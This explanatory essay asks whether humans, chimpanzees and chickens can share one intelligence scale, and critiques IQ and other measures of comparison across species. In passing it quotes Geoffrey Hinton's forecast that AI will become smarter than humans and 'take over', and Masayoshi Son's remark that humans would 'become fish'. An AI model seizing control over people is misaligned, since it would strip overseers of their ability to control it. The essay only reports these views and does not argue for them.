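# IQ across species: whether humans, chimpanzees and chickens can be ranked on one scale of intelligence

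## What does it mean to say that humans are far more intelligent than chimpanzees and chickens?

Most people take it as obvious that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and chimpanzees more intelligent than chickens. Scholars have ranked living things in roughly this way since antiquity, mostly to say where humans stand in nature. Over the last two decades, people who argue about artificial intelligence have drawn animals and humans as points on a line and extended it to machines. They use the distance between a human and a chimpanzee, or a human and a chicken, to illustrate how far above us a machine might stand.

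An IQ score measures how far a person's test result is above or below the average for their age, which is set at 100. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise that tendency with a statistical factor called the general factor, or g. Comparative cognition is the experimental study of how different species perceive, learn, remember and reason. A superintelligence would be a system that greatly outperforms humans in virtually all cognitive domains of interest.

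"Intelligence" is harder to define. A 2020 review of the animal evidence, *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, accepts as fair an older complaint that, until researchers agree on a definition that permits a quantitative scale, nobody is entitled to say whether species differ in how much intelligence they have. It favors comparing species on specific capacities that an experimenter can define and measure. People who draw species along a line of intelligence for an audience seldom specify such capacities.

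### Einstein, the chimpanzee and the mouse

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, drew an influential version of the line for his lectures on the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself. As he describes it in *My Childhood Role Model*, a 2008 essay on the site Read the Sequences, a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein are all near the left end, with the two humans side by side, and the line continues to the right, far past any human. He argues that the everyday view of intelligence is parochial, because the scale seems to run from the village idiot to Einstein only because other humans are the only minds we deal with socially.

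Yudkowsky bases this spacing on anatomy. Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and their genetic differences are at most minor "engine tweaks". He argues that the "brain-design-distance" between the two men is therefore tiny compared with the distance between the village idiot and a chimpanzee. He adds that a chimpanzee couldn't tell the two men apart.

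Yudkowsky was arguing against a scale that Carl Shulman, another writer on the future of AI, had noticed in some academics' discussions of transhumanism (the project of enhancing humans by technology). These academics seemed to place a mouse, a chimpanzee, a village idiot, an average human, a college professor, Einstein and a "transhuman" at even intervals. At the 2006 Singularity Summit, Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, told Yudkowsky that his diagram seemed wrong and that Einstein "should be way off on the right."

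Yudkowsky recalls that he was speechless. For him, the right side of the line belonged to things like a "Jupiter Brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet, and the galactic minds of science fiction. He concedes in the same essay that arguing from fiction is a fallacy. He also argues, without relying on fiction, that human brains evolved for hunting and arguing over the meat rather than for research, and that a person needs full concentration to multiply two three-digit numbers without paper. That is a decent reason to think intelligence can exceed Einstein's, but it has no bearing on whether Einstein is closer to the village idiot than the village idiot is to a chimpanzee.

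Neither man disputed the order of the points or, it seems, any fact about mice, chimpanzees or physicists. They disagreed about the spacing, and they had no common unit to settle it. Yudkowsky was measuring differences in brain design. The essay doesn't give Hofstadter's reasons, but achievement is also a reasonable thing to measure, and anyone who measures it will place Einstein far from most people, who couldn't do in a lifetime what he did in physics.

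The anatomical argument is also incomplete. Chimpanzees have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum too, so the list of shared parts cannot by itself put the village idiot nearer to Einstein than to the chimpanzee. Yudkowsky needs some further difference between chimpanzee and human brains, which may well exist. He also needs a rule for turning a difference in design into a difference in ability, since a small change to an engine can make a large change to what it does. He uses the spacing to argue about how quickly AI might pass from the level of the least able humans to that of the most able, so any problem with the spacing is also a problem for that argument.

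### The chicken and the goldfish

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on the foundations of AI, predicted that AI would get smarter than humans and take over, and said, "if you want to know what that feels like, ask a chicken." He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. That September, TIME profiled him in its first list of the most influential people in AI (Jacobs, 2023, *How We Chose the TIME100 Most Influential People in AI*).

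Hinton has since repeated the line with a change. In an interview published in May 2025 by New Zealand's public broadcaster (RNZ, 2025), he said the chicken is the one to ask about what it is like "not to be the apex intelligence". This wording is about rank, whereas the 2023 version was about life under something that has taken over. Hinton evidently treats the two as nearly the same, and many of his listeners probably did too.

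Hinton relies less on a single scale when he writes at more length. In the TIME essay *AI Is the Next Industrial Revolution* (Hinton, 2025), he claims that large AI systems know thousands of times as much as any one person, but are only about as creative as an average person and not nearly as creative as Newton or Shakespeare. A single point on one scale cannot show both that AI is far ahead of every human in knowledge and that it is about average in creativity. Yet he also gives a prediction, which he attributes to most experts, that AI will be much smarter than humans "at almost everything" within 20 years. If that comes true, AI would be ahead on both measures.

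Einstein still serves as a marker of AI progress. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reported Hinton's view that the gap between the best AI and Einstein will close over roughly the next 20 years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of such forecasts, answered that builders of language models are not creating beings, only "interactive fiction". His objection concerned what the systems are and whether they experience anything, so one could accept it fully and still think that a machine will outdo Einstein at physics.

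Masayoshi Son, the head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank and a major backer of OpenAI, told South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, in Seoul on 5 December 2025 that the difference between a human brain and that of a goldfish is "10,000 times", according to RTÉ's *Softbank's Son says super AI could make humans like fish*. He said AI would exceed humans by the same factor and "we will become fish". Neither RTÉ nor RTHK's *Prodigal Son bowled over by advanced AI catch* (2025) gives a unit for the 10,000, so it could be a count of cells, a measure of speed, or a figure of speech.

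Son meant the comparison to be reassuring. He told Lee that people try to keep their pets happy, and that an artificial superintelligence would have no need to eat us because it does not eat protein. Hinton's chicken and Son's goldfish both rank below us in intelligence, yet the two men draw opposite lessons from this. Something besides the ranking must therefore decide how the more intelligent party treats the less intelligent one.

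### Four claims in one line

A drawing like Yudkowsky's or a remark like Son's combines several claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

1. The order claim: species stand in an order of intelligence, with chickens below chimpanzees and chimpanzees below humans.
2. The distance claim: the gaps between species have sizes, so that one gap can be larger than another, or 10,000 times something.
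3. The power claim: a species' place in the order explains its power over the species below it.
4. The extension claim: the same line continues past humans, and machines can have a place on it.

Saying how far apart species are in intelligence requires more information than ranking them. Someone who knows only the finishing order of a race can't tell whether the winner led by a second or a minute. Yudkowsky and Hofstadter likewise had an order but no measure of the distances. Son's "10,000 times smarter" requires still more, because a multiple makes sense only on a scale with a true zero, such as weight, and nobody has said what zero intelligence would be or how far above it a goldfish is.

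Putting species in order is also harder than it looks. If one species outdid another at every mental task, nearly everyone would rank it higher, but the ranking is less clear when each does better at some tasks. *Old and New Approaches to Animal Cognition* (Bräuer, Hanus and colleagues, 2020) describes a case that goes against the usual ranking: domesticated animals such as dogs can follow a human's pointing finger to hidden food, while apes mostly don't do so reliably unless they have spent a great deal of time with people. Dogs do better than chimpanzees on that task, but nobody concludes that they are more intelligent. The reason must be that some tasks count for more than others, and then the ranking depends on who decides how much each task counts. Mathematicians describe this situation as a partial order, in which some pairs can be ranked and others cannot.

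Humans have power over chickens, which they keep in pens. Individual intelligence may explain this, but so may hands, language, sheer numbers and cumulative culture (the build-up of skills over generations beyond what one individual could invent alone). Some of these may themselves depend on intelligence. We can't tell from this difference in power alone which explanation is right.

The extension claim assumes that chimpanzees have more of some quality than mice do, and that a machine could have more of that same quality than Einstein did. This is a substantial assumption, and the ordinary definition of superintelligence does not depend on it. That definition compares a system with human performance across cognitive domains, so it would apply even if nobody could rank a hen against a chimpanzee.

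### The ladder and the tree

The order claim has a long history. Aristotle ranked nature by perfection, placing animals above plants and humans above the other animals, and later writers put angels and God at the top. This scheme is called the *scala naturae* (ladder of nature) in Latin and the Great Chain of Being in English. *Trees and networks before and after Darwin* recounts that Charles de Bouelles gave the hierarchy 25 levels, four of which were earth, water, air and fire. Juan Eusebio Nieremberg wrote in 1635 that in nature "There is no gap, no break, no dispersion of forms". The Chinese naturalist Li Shizhen also used a ranking, which went from insects through fish, reptiles, birds and beasts to humans. *Before Linnaeus and Darwin* reports that he described this order as running "from humble to noble".

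Charles Darwin's theory of common descent replaced the ladder of species with a branching tree, in which no species ranks highest. But Darwin kept part of the older picture when he wrote about minds. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, point to his remark that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals "certainly is one of degree and not of kind". Darwin was connecting humans to the rest of nature by judging other minds on their similarity to ours.

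Psychologists continued in that spirit for about a century, using what they called the "phylogenetic" or "phyletic" scale. Harry Harlow, an American psychologist who worked with monkeys, wrote in 1958 that animals' abilities on learning problems would roughly match their positions on the scale. In the 1960s M. E. Bitterman compared fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys on tasks such as habit reversal, in which an animal learns to choose one of two stimuli, then the other, then the first again, many times over. Rats got markedly faster over successive reversals, but fish did not. Turtles behaved like fish on visual problems. Bitterman interpreted these differences as steps up the phyletic scale.

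William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell attacked this approach in *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969), calling comparisons like Bitterman's "capricious". They argued that fish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys are not stages in a single evolutionary sequence. Dewey (2007), in an online psychology textbook, points out that no cat ever descended from a rat, and no human ever descended from a chimpanzee. All these animals are alive now, and each lineage has been evolving separately for millions of years. A rat that got a little smarter would not start to think like a cat. The diagram in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Methods in Comparative Cognition* shows how much branching there has been. It starts from a hypothetical ancestor of about 550 million years ago, and the molluscs alone split into snails, clams, chitons and the line of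 octopuses and squid.

They were right about descent, and their opponents mostly said so. But this weakens the order claim less than people often suppose, since one can rank a city's buildings by height although none of them grew out of another. Greenberg (1995) makes a similar argument in *Anagenetic Theory in Comparative Psychology*. He follows Gilbert Gottlieb in holding that psychologists may sort species into grades, levels of increasing complexity or improvement, regardless of descent. Stephen Jay Gould, a palaeontologist who opposed the idea of progress in evolution, partly supported this view. He wrote in 1976 that comparing a fish, a reptile, a tree shrew, a monkey and a man was "both valid and valuable" even though the series is not a line of descent, but added that the procedure had an "inevitably subjective basis".

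The defence is weak because there is no agreed measure for ranking animals, as there is for ranking buildings by height. Greenberg prefers behavioural plasticity, meaning how far an animal can alter what it does. The scheme he builds on sorts animals into five levels, with all the primates together at the top. He finds the top level too crowded and proposes to divide it into primates without language, apes that have learned some language, and *Homo sapiens*. The highest levels therefore measure language, which is the human speciality. A critic could fairly reply that this favours humans just as grading by echolocation would favour bats. Some of his other evidence supports comparing distant species but not ranking them. For example, he cites the observation that tests on sea urchin eggs would have exposed the dangers of the drug thalidomide where tests on adult mammals did not.

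Researchers still disagree about whether and how species differ in intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, reject what they describe as a dominant approach in comparative psychology, which treats general intelligence as a quantity that varies continuously across the tree of life. Some supporters of this approach explicitly compare differences between species to differences between individual people, so that something like g would distinguish species as it distinguishes people. At the other extreme, Euan Macphail proposed in the 1980s that vertebrates other than humans do not differ in intelligence at all. *In what sense are dogs special?*, a 2018 review of canine cognition, notes that the idea of a single ordering has recently been revived but does not endorse it. The review also rejects Macphail's view, arguing that species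 do differ but that the differences have to be understood through each animal's ecology and ancestry.

Leadbeater and Thornton think the field is moving away from the search for a hierarchy. Their verdict may be somewhat premature, since they are introducing a collection of papers that argues for that move, and Barton and Barrett, in the same collection, call the rival approach dominant. Bräuer and colleagues object that researchers have tended to treat human cognition as both the standard and the maximum, and to assume that skills which go together in people also go together in other animals. Defenders of the hierarchy can still rank chickens, chimpanzees and humans, even if evolution is a branching tree, but to answer this objection they need a measure chosen for some better reason than that humans do well on it, and a way to apply it to chickens.

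## Can an IQ score be given to an animal?

Experimenters have given IQ tests to apes, and one gorilla became famous for her scores. IQ is the obvious measure for those who defend ranking species on one scale, because psychologists have refined the tests for more than a century and most people know roughly what a score of 100 or 140 means. But a person's score gets its meaning from a comparison with other people, and it is much less clear what an animal's score should be compared with.

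### From a raw score to an IQ

The tester first counts the right answers. This count, the raw score, means little by itself, since 52 out of 60 could be brilliant on a hard test and poor on an easy one. The publisher has therefore already given the test to a norm group, a sample of people whose results fix what each IQ score means. From their results the publisher works out two figures for each age: the mean, which is the ordinary average, and the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around it. The formula is then:

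IQ = 100 + 15 × (raw score − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 30-year-olds average 40 right answers on a 60-question test, with a standard deviation of 8. A 30-year-old with 52 right answers is 12 above the mean, or 1.5 standard deviations, so her IQ is 100 + 15 × 1.5 = 122.5. Someone of the same age with 28 right answers has an IQ of 77.5. The 100 and the 15 are conventions, and publishers could have picked 500 and 100 instead without changing anyone's rank.

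Test publishers scale IQ scores to fit a bell-shaped curve, the normal distribution, so each score corresponds to a degree of rarity. About 1 person in 44 scores 130 or more. An IQ of 160 is 4 standard deviations above the mean, and about 1 person in 32,000 scores that high. A norm group of a few thousand people probably won't include any of them, so a score of 160 already depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve.

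An IQ of 0 is 6.67 standard deviations below the mean. Under the normal curve, about 1 person in 76 billion scores that low, and only about 8 billion people are alive. Real populations have more very low scorers than the curve implies, because of genetic conditions and brain injuries, but no norm group is nearly large enough to distinguish an IQ of 0 from an IQ of 10. If everyone alive took the test and the curve held exactly, scores would range from about 5 to about 195, so an IQ outside that range wouldn't describe anyone's place among living people.

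### Comparing a chimpanzee with chimpanzees or with people

A primatologist could build a norm group by giving several hundred chimpanzees the same tasks. She would work out the mean and standard deviation of their scores and apply the IQ formula. The average chimpanzee would have an IQ of 100, because the formula gives 100 to whoever is average in the norm group. If she did the same with chickens, the average chicken would also have an IQ of 100. These scores might help identify which chimpanzees or chickens are unusually good at the tasks, but they couldn't show that chimpanzees are more intelligent than chickens.

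Even within our own species, the same IQ score can reflect different performance at different times. During the 20th century, people in many countries did better and better on IQ tests, a trend called the Flynn effect after the researcher James Flynn. When publishers revise a test, they give it to a new norm group and set the average back to 100. The average person had an IQ of 100 in both 1950 and 2000, although the average person in 2000 would usually do better on the same questions.

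The alternative is to score the animal against people. On the invented test above, a chimpanzee that answered nothing would get 100 − 15 × 40/8 = 25, the same as anyone who left the paper blank. On another 60-question test, where people average 45 with a standard deviation of 6, a blank paper would get −12.5. If every question had four options, a chicken that pecked at random would get about 15 right, which is an IQ of 53 on the first test and 25 on the second. These scores don't measure the chicken's intelligence, because they depend on how well people do on each test and how widely their scores spread.

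Test publishers avoid such absurd scores by setting a minimum. *Assessing general cognitive and adaptive abilities in adults with Down syndrome*, a systematic review, gives the lowest obtainable full IQ as 36, 40 and 45 on three different tests. The people it covers often score close to these limits. One group had a median IQ of 41 on a Spanish version of the test with a minimum of 40. If the Spanish version has the same minimum, at least half of that group scored 40 or 41, and the test barely distinguished between them, a problem psychologists call a floor effect.

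Floor effects are worse in the separate parts of a test. *Improving IQ measurement in intellectual disabilities using true deviation from population norms* found that 82.6% of subtest scores were the lowest the scoring allowed among people with IQs in the 40s, compared with 37% among people with IQs in the 50s and 20% among those in the 60s. To address this, the researchers calculated how far each person's raw performance lay from the population average instead of stopping at the lowest listed score. These deviation scores were better spread out and correlated more strongly with vocabulary, non-verbal reasoning and adaptive behaviour (the practical skills of everyday life).

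The remedy shows that a test can measure ability below its lowest listed score, but it works only if the person gets some questions right and others wrong for reasons to do with ability. The researchers could also check the new scores against other facts about the same people. For a chimpanzee that gets nothing right, the formula would give the same −12.5 or 25 again.

### Mental age, and an ape that stops growing up

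Early IQ tests used a different calculation, which is where the word "quotient" comes from. The tester found the age at which an average child does as well as the person tested, called this the mental age, and divided it by the person's actual age:

ratio IQ = (mental age / actual age) × 100

Ratio IQ looks more promising for animals, because a young child and an ape can attempt many of the same tasks. An ape that performs like an average child of two and a half has a ratio IQ of 100 if it is also two and a half years old. If the ape is fifteen, the same performance gives it a ratio IQ of 17.

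The formula assumes that the test-taker develops at the human rate. Consider an ape that reached a mental age of five when it was six and then made no further progress. It would score 83 at six, 50 at ten and 25 at twenty, even though its abilities had not declined. The assumption also inflates apes' scores early in life, because infant tests largely test movement and apes gain general control of their bodies sooner than children do. An orangutan once reportedly scored about 200 on an infant test. A foal can stand within hours of birth, so it would do even better on a test item about standing.

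Even for people, the formula stops working at around age 16, when mental age levels off while actual age keeps rising. Testers therefore divided every adult's mental age by 16. Nobody has established the equivalent age for a gorilla.

### Koko's IQ

Koko was a female western lowland gorilla, born at the San Francisco Zoo in July 1971. Francine Patterson, then a graduate student at Stanford, began teaching her signs from American Sign Language a year later. Patterson also gave her children's intelligence tests between September 1972 and May 1977. *The Education of Koko* (Patterson and Linden, 1981) reports that her scores were consistently between 70 and 90.

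*The Case for the Personhood of Gorillas* (1993), a later essay by Patterson and Wendy Gordon, lists seven of the results. The last column of the table below gives the ratio IQ that a human adult would get for performing exactly as Koko did, calculated from the listed mental ages with 16 years as the divisor.

| Date | Test | Koko's age (months) | Mental age (months) | Reported IQ | Adult with the same mental age |
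|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 1975 | Stanford-Binet | 43 | 37 | 86.0 | 19 |
| Apr 1975 | McCarthy | 45 | 32 | 73.0 | 17 |
| Jul 1975 | Stanford-Binet | 48 | 44 | 91.7 | 23 |
| Nov 1975 | Wechsler Preschool | 51 | 37 | 71.0 | 19 |
| Jan 1976 | Stanford-Binet | 54 | 46 | 85.2 | 24 |
| Jul 1976 | Peabody vocabulary | 60 | 49 | 81.6 | 26 |
| Dec 1976 | Kuhlmann-Anderson | 65 | 56 | 84.8 | 29 |

People have often repeated Koko's IQ as if it placed a grown gorilla a little below the average human adult. Her best result matched the performance of a child of four years and eight months. That is impressive for a five-year-old gorilla, but it would indicate a severe disability in a human adult. The last column doesn't give her "real" IQ either, because she was still a child of her species when she took the tests, and an adult human is no better a standard for her than a human five-year-old.

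Patterson called it "specious" to compare Koko's IQ directly with a human infant's, because the two species mature differently. She thought the steady growth in Koko's mental age was more significant. It rose by 19 months over 22 months in 1975 and 1976, which is decent evidence that Koko was learning to do more of what the tests required. Yet the 1993 essay, which argues that gorillas should have basic moral rights, introduces her with Stanford-Binet scores of "between 85 and 95" and doesn't repeat the warning. The highest Stanford-Binet score in its table is 91.7.

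Koko's results on individual tasks are more informative than her total scores. At four and a half, she did better than the average six-year-old at telling same from different and at spotting flaws in drawings. She did worse than children her own age at drawing a path through a maze, fitting puzzle pieces together and answering in words. Two test-takers can both get an IQ of 85 with quite different strengths and weaknesses, and Koko's were not those of a typical child.

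She also resisted testing, and Patterson and Linden counted ten ways she spoiled a test, such as always choosing the picture in the same corner, requesting candy, or staring at the right picture while pointing to a wrong one. They attributed much of this to boredom and stubbornness. They may have been right, and they were looking for a way to film her gaze to check. Until someone checks, though, their interpretation makes it hard for any result to count against her, because a wrong answer may show only stubbornness.

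Critics also objected that Patterson and her assistants gave and scored the tests themselves, without outside observers. People who know an answer can unintentionally signal it to an animal. Patterson reports that on some tests the tester didn't know the right answers, but the published accounts don't establish this for all of them. In 2004, 27 years after the last test in the series, critics were still asking for a test of Koko as an adult. Her signing was even more controversial. Bower writes in *Koko the gorilla is gone, but she left a legacy* that Patterson's claims that Koko could converse in a humanlike way drew much scientific criticism. That dispute affects the IQ scores because several of the tests relied on Koko understanding words.

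### What a difference of 15 points means

Even if all these practical problems were solved and a gorilla scored an IQ of 60 on an undisputed test, it would still be unclear how far its intelligence was below that of a human with an IQ of 100. The answer depends on the type of scale. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens published the standard classification of scales in 1946.

An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing order of a race. An interval scale also has equal steps. On the Celsius scale, for example, going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change in temperature as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the point where water freezes. A ratio scale, such as weight, has equal steps and a true zero, so one weight can be twice another.

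IQ is at best an interval scale, and there is some doubt about that. Publishers often rank the raw scores of the norm group and then give each rank the matching IQ on a normal curve. Going from 100 to 115 moves a person past about a third of the population, while going from 145 to 160 moves them past about 13 people in 10,000. Both gains are one standard deviation, but nobody has shown that they are the same gain in ability. IQ points therefore can't settle Yudkowsky's disagreement with Hofstadter about how far apart the village idiot and Einstein are, let alone how far either is from a chimpanzee.

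It makes no sense to call one IQ score a multiple of another, because the ratio depends on the mean and standard deviation that test publishers choose. An IQ of 140 is twice an IQ of 70, but if publishers had set the mean at 500 and the standard deviation at 100, the same two people would score 767 and 300, a ratio of more than two and a half. Son's "10,000 times" has the same defect. As an IQ ratio, it would give a goldfish 0.01 to our 100, which is less than 7 standard deviations below the average person and only slightly below the lowest-scoring human alive.

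### When equal scores do not mean equal ability

Comparing two groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same ability in the same way in both. *Relating Measurement Invariance, Cross-Level Invariance, and Multilevel Reliability* gives the example of a mathematics question set out in words. Girls are on average better readers than boys, so a girl and a boy who are equally good at mathematics may not be equally likely to answer it correctly. Part of the difference in their scores would then be due to reading.

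Psychologists can test for this. In a simple model, a person's score on each part of a test is

score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The loading is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and the intercept is the score that someone at ability zero would get. Suppose two people have an ability of 10 and a loading of 2, but the intercept is 5 in one person's group and 0 in the other's. Apart from error, they will score 25 and 20, and the five-point gap comes entirely from the intercepts.

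Researchers therefore check invariance in stages, asking first whether the same parts of the test go together in both groups, then whether the loadings match, and then whether the intercepts match. If all three hold, a difference between the groups' average scores can count as a difference in the ability itself. *Measurement Invariance and Latent Mean Differences in the Reynolds Intellectual Assessment Scales* reports that four subtests of a German intelligence test passed all three checks between people with and without a migration background. The groups differed in how much score variation was left over as error, but comparing averages doesn't require that to match.

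*WISC-V Measurement Invariance According to Sex and Age*, which discusses a widely used children's test, points out that when a test doesn't measure the same thing across groups, the remedy may be to give a group its own norms. If chimpanzees had their own norms, their average score would be 100, but each score would only compare a chimpanzee with other chimpanzees.

Some questions on Koko's tests work differently for gorillas and children. In one, the child had to point to where they would run to get out of the rain, choosing from a hat, a spoon, a tree and a house. Koko chose the tree, which is a sensible answer for a gorilla but a mistake under the scoring rules. In another, which called for two things that are good to eat, she chose the apple and the flower over the ice-cream sundae.

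Removing a few such questions would not be enough. In a language comprehension test whose testers didn't know the answers, Koko picked the right picture for 72% of single words, against 20% for guessing. For phrases such as "happy lady sleeping", she scored 48%, about twice the rate for guessing. When a gorilla with this level of comprehension fails a question on an IQ test, the tester can't easily tell whether she couldn't solve the problem or didn't understand the task.

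A child who hears little English at home can also get a low score on an English vocabulary test, whatever her ability to learn words. *Modeling Floor Effects in Standardized Vocabulary Test Scores* describes children from low-income families of varied cultures and languages who took a later edition of the Peabody vocabulary test than Koko did. Most of their scores were near the bottom.

### Item response theory

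The best reply available to a defender of the single scale comes from item response theory, the set of statistical models behind many modern tests. It drops the idea that a score is just a count of right answers. The models estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together, on one scale. In the simplest version, the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the two:

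chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. It rises to 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to 88% when it is two units above. Each extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, for any person and any question. This improves on counting standard deviations because a step on the scale now corresponds to a fixed change in what somebody can be expected to do.

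With this theory, psychologists can also compare people who answered mostly different questions. Five-year-olds and fifteen-year-olds need different tests, but if each age group shares some questions with the next, a psychologist can link the tests in a chain. A defender of the single scale could propose the same for species. Chimpanzees and two-year-old children can both look for hidden food, two-year-olds share other tasks with four-year-olds, and so on up to adults. In principle, the chain would give the distance from a chimpanzee to an adult human in the same units as the distance between two adults.

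The comparison then depends on the shared tasks at the bottom of the chain. If these tasks have the same order of difficulty for chimpanzees as for children, with the same spacing between them, both sets of results can go on one scale. If the order differs, no adjustment can make the results comparable. The order may well differ between species, since following a pointing finger to food is easy for dogs and hard for most apes.

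Even if the tasks fell in the same order of difficulty for chimpanzees and children, their scores might not be comparable. Suppose the chimpanzees distrust the apparatus or don't see what the experimenter wants, and this makes every task harder for them by the same amount. The order and spacing of the tasks would still match the children's, but the model would underestimate the chimpanzees' ability by that amount. The experimenter could not detect this error from the pattern of right and wrong answers and would need another check, such as changing the apparatus to see whether the chimpanzees improve.

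Even the equal steps are partly a matter of choice. Each step multiplies the odds of success by the same factor because the model uses that particular curve. Someone could stretch the ability scale at one end, change the curve to match, and predict the same answers. So item response theory offers a useful unit with a clear meaning, which IQ lacks, but it doesn't show that intelligence itself comes in those units.

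Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021) argue in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* that ability in these models is relative to the population used to estimate it, so it can't properly be compared with the ability of another population, even one that takes the same test. That seems too strong if the two populations share questions that work the same way in both, because such questions are meant to link their scores. But the objection is a serious one for comparisons between species, because nobody can assume that such questions exist.

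They also point out that test designers discard questions that everybody gets right or everybody gets wrong, because these don't help to distinguish one person from another. This is sensible for a test of people, but it gives an IQ test for adults little reason to include things that nearly all humans can do and no chimpanzee can, such as holding an ordinary conversation. Those abilities are a large part of what people have in mind when they call humans more intelligent.

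They instead define difficulty without reference to who takes the test, for example by how much a solver must hold in memory. They plot the success rate at each level of difficulty and take the area under the curve as a measure of capability. An agent that solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder has a capability of 5, regardless of how others perform. An agent that solves half of the problems up to difficulty 10 and none beyond also has a capability of 5.

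Scoring animals by the difficulty of the tasks they can do could work well for a single kind of task, and might even allow one score to be a multiple of another. If difficulty is the number of items to remember, the scale has a true zero, and an animal that can remember eight items has twice the span of one that can remember four. It is much harder to say how many remembered items are as difficult as a given detour around a fence. Without a way to compare difficulty across tasks, a researcher has one scale for memory and another for detours, but no general scale on which to place an animal.

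### An IQ of 6,455

In *Superintelligence* (2014), one of the best-known warnings about advanced AI, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether IQ could describe such a machine. He says a familiar metric for any thinking system would be convenient, but he asks "then what?" about a hypothetical future AI with an IQ of 6,455.

An IQ of 6,455 is (6,455 − 100) / 15, or about 424, standard deviations above the human average. On the normal curve, the chance that a person scores that high is 1 in a number with nearly 39,000 digits. The score doesn't usefully describe rarity among people, because no one has ever come close to it. It can't describe an amount of ability either, because IQ has no unit of ability that could be added up 424 times.

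Bostrom's own objection is that IQ scores are informative only insofar as we know how they correlate with outcomes that matter in practice, and nobody has data on what things with an IQ of 6,455 do. He adds that an AI with that score might not even have the general intelligence of a normal adult, since it could be a bundle of special-purpose programs that are extraordinarily good at typical test questions and not much else. The same problem applies to Koko's score at the lower end of the scale. A child with an IQ of 85 is likely to learn to read and do arithmetic, but a gorilla's score of 85 gives no reason to expect the same.

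Bostrom also rejects Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, because chess isn't what he is interested in, which is a fair objection. A difference in Elo rating predicts how often one player will beat another, using much the same mathematics as item response theory. Humans and computers can share this scale because they play the same game against each other. Very different minds can therefore be placed on one scale if they face the same tasks under the same rules, but the scale measures skill at those tasks.

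Instead, he lists strategically important tasks, including planning, persuasion, hacking and technological research, and asks whether a system has the skills to succeed at each, which avoids the need for a single number. Just before he dismisses IQ, though, he suggests that a superintelligence might be smart compared with us in the way that an average human is smart compared with a beetle or a worm. He offers no scale for that difference, and it would be hard to measure for all the same reasons that apply to an IQ of 6,455.

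### What IQ does well

Among people, IQ scores are connected to outcomes, as Bostrom requires. He cites data showing that people with an IQ of 130 are more likely than people with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and to do well in a wide range of mentally demanding jobs. This is true on average, with many exceptions, since effort, health and opportunity also matter. The score is still useful to know, and testing someone takes only an hour or two.

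Psychologists also use scores to help recognise intellectual disability and decide who needs support. They have to watch for the floor effects described above, but they don't rely on IQ alone and can compare a score with how the person copes at home, at school or at work. When a test seems unfair to a group, researchers can give it to hundreds of its members and look for questions that work differently for them.

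Interpreting an IQ score depends on comparing people with others of about the same age, on a test whose instructions they understand, in a society where many earlier test-takers have already gone through school and work. A psychologist can make a reasonable prediction about the schoolwork of a ten-year-old with an IQ of 130 because psychologists have followed many other ten-year-olds who took such tests.

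## What goes wrong when different species take the same test?

An examiner can explain a test to a ten-year-old but not to a fish, so comparative psychologists give an animal a reason to use what it knows, usually food. For example, they hide a treat under one of two cups, let the animal search, and compare its success rate with the rate expected from guessing. An animal that clearly does better than guessing must have picked up some useful information. One that doesn't may lack the ability, but it may also be not hungry, afraid of the table, or unable to tell the cups apart.

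M. E. Bitterman had found that rats, but not fish, got faster at habit reversal. In 1965 he worried that the test itself might explain the fishes' poor results. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* quotes his list of possible reasons, which included "sensory demand, motor demand, degree of hunger, or attractiveness of reward". He called these contextual variables, features of the test situation that change a score without changing the ability tested.

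An experimenter trying to be fair can give every species the same task or adapt the task to each one. Bastos and Taylor (2020) explain in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* why neither works well. Two species may understand the same task differently, and adapting the task may itself cause the difference in scores. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, but researchers comparing species lack the large samples and shared language that help psychologists deal with it in people.

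### Six things that can change a score

**Senses.** Cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger fish, have beaten chimpanzees, orangutans and capuchin monkeys at a feeding problem that Bräuer and colleagues describe. Each animal chose between two plates that held the same food but differed in colour and pattern. One plate always stayed, while the other disappeared unless the animal ate from it first, so an animal could get both helpings only by starting with the temporary plate. Capuchins readily learned the task, however, when experimenters coloured the food instead of the plates, or hid the food. The monkeys had presumably been looking at the food rather than the plate, which carried the clue.

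In the trap-tube task, an animal uses a stick to get food out of a tube without letting it drop into a trap in the floor. Apes learned much faster when they could pull the food towards themselves instead of pushing it away, according to Bastos and Taylor. They also passed a harder check, in which the experimenter turned the tube upside down so that the trap no longer mattered. An experimenter who had tried only the pushing version could easily have concluded that apes don't understand traps.

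**Motivation.** Most experiments on human patience had rewarded people with money, and people looked far more patient than apes. When Rosati and colleagues used food instead, people became much less patient, and in another waiting task chimpanzees waited longer than human adults. Motivation may also distort comparisons within a species. Bastos and Taylor cite an experiment in which 200 pheasant chicks tried three foraging tasks and no chick was consistently better than the others. They take this as a sign that the chicks differed mainly in motivation, though the three tasks may have required different abilities.

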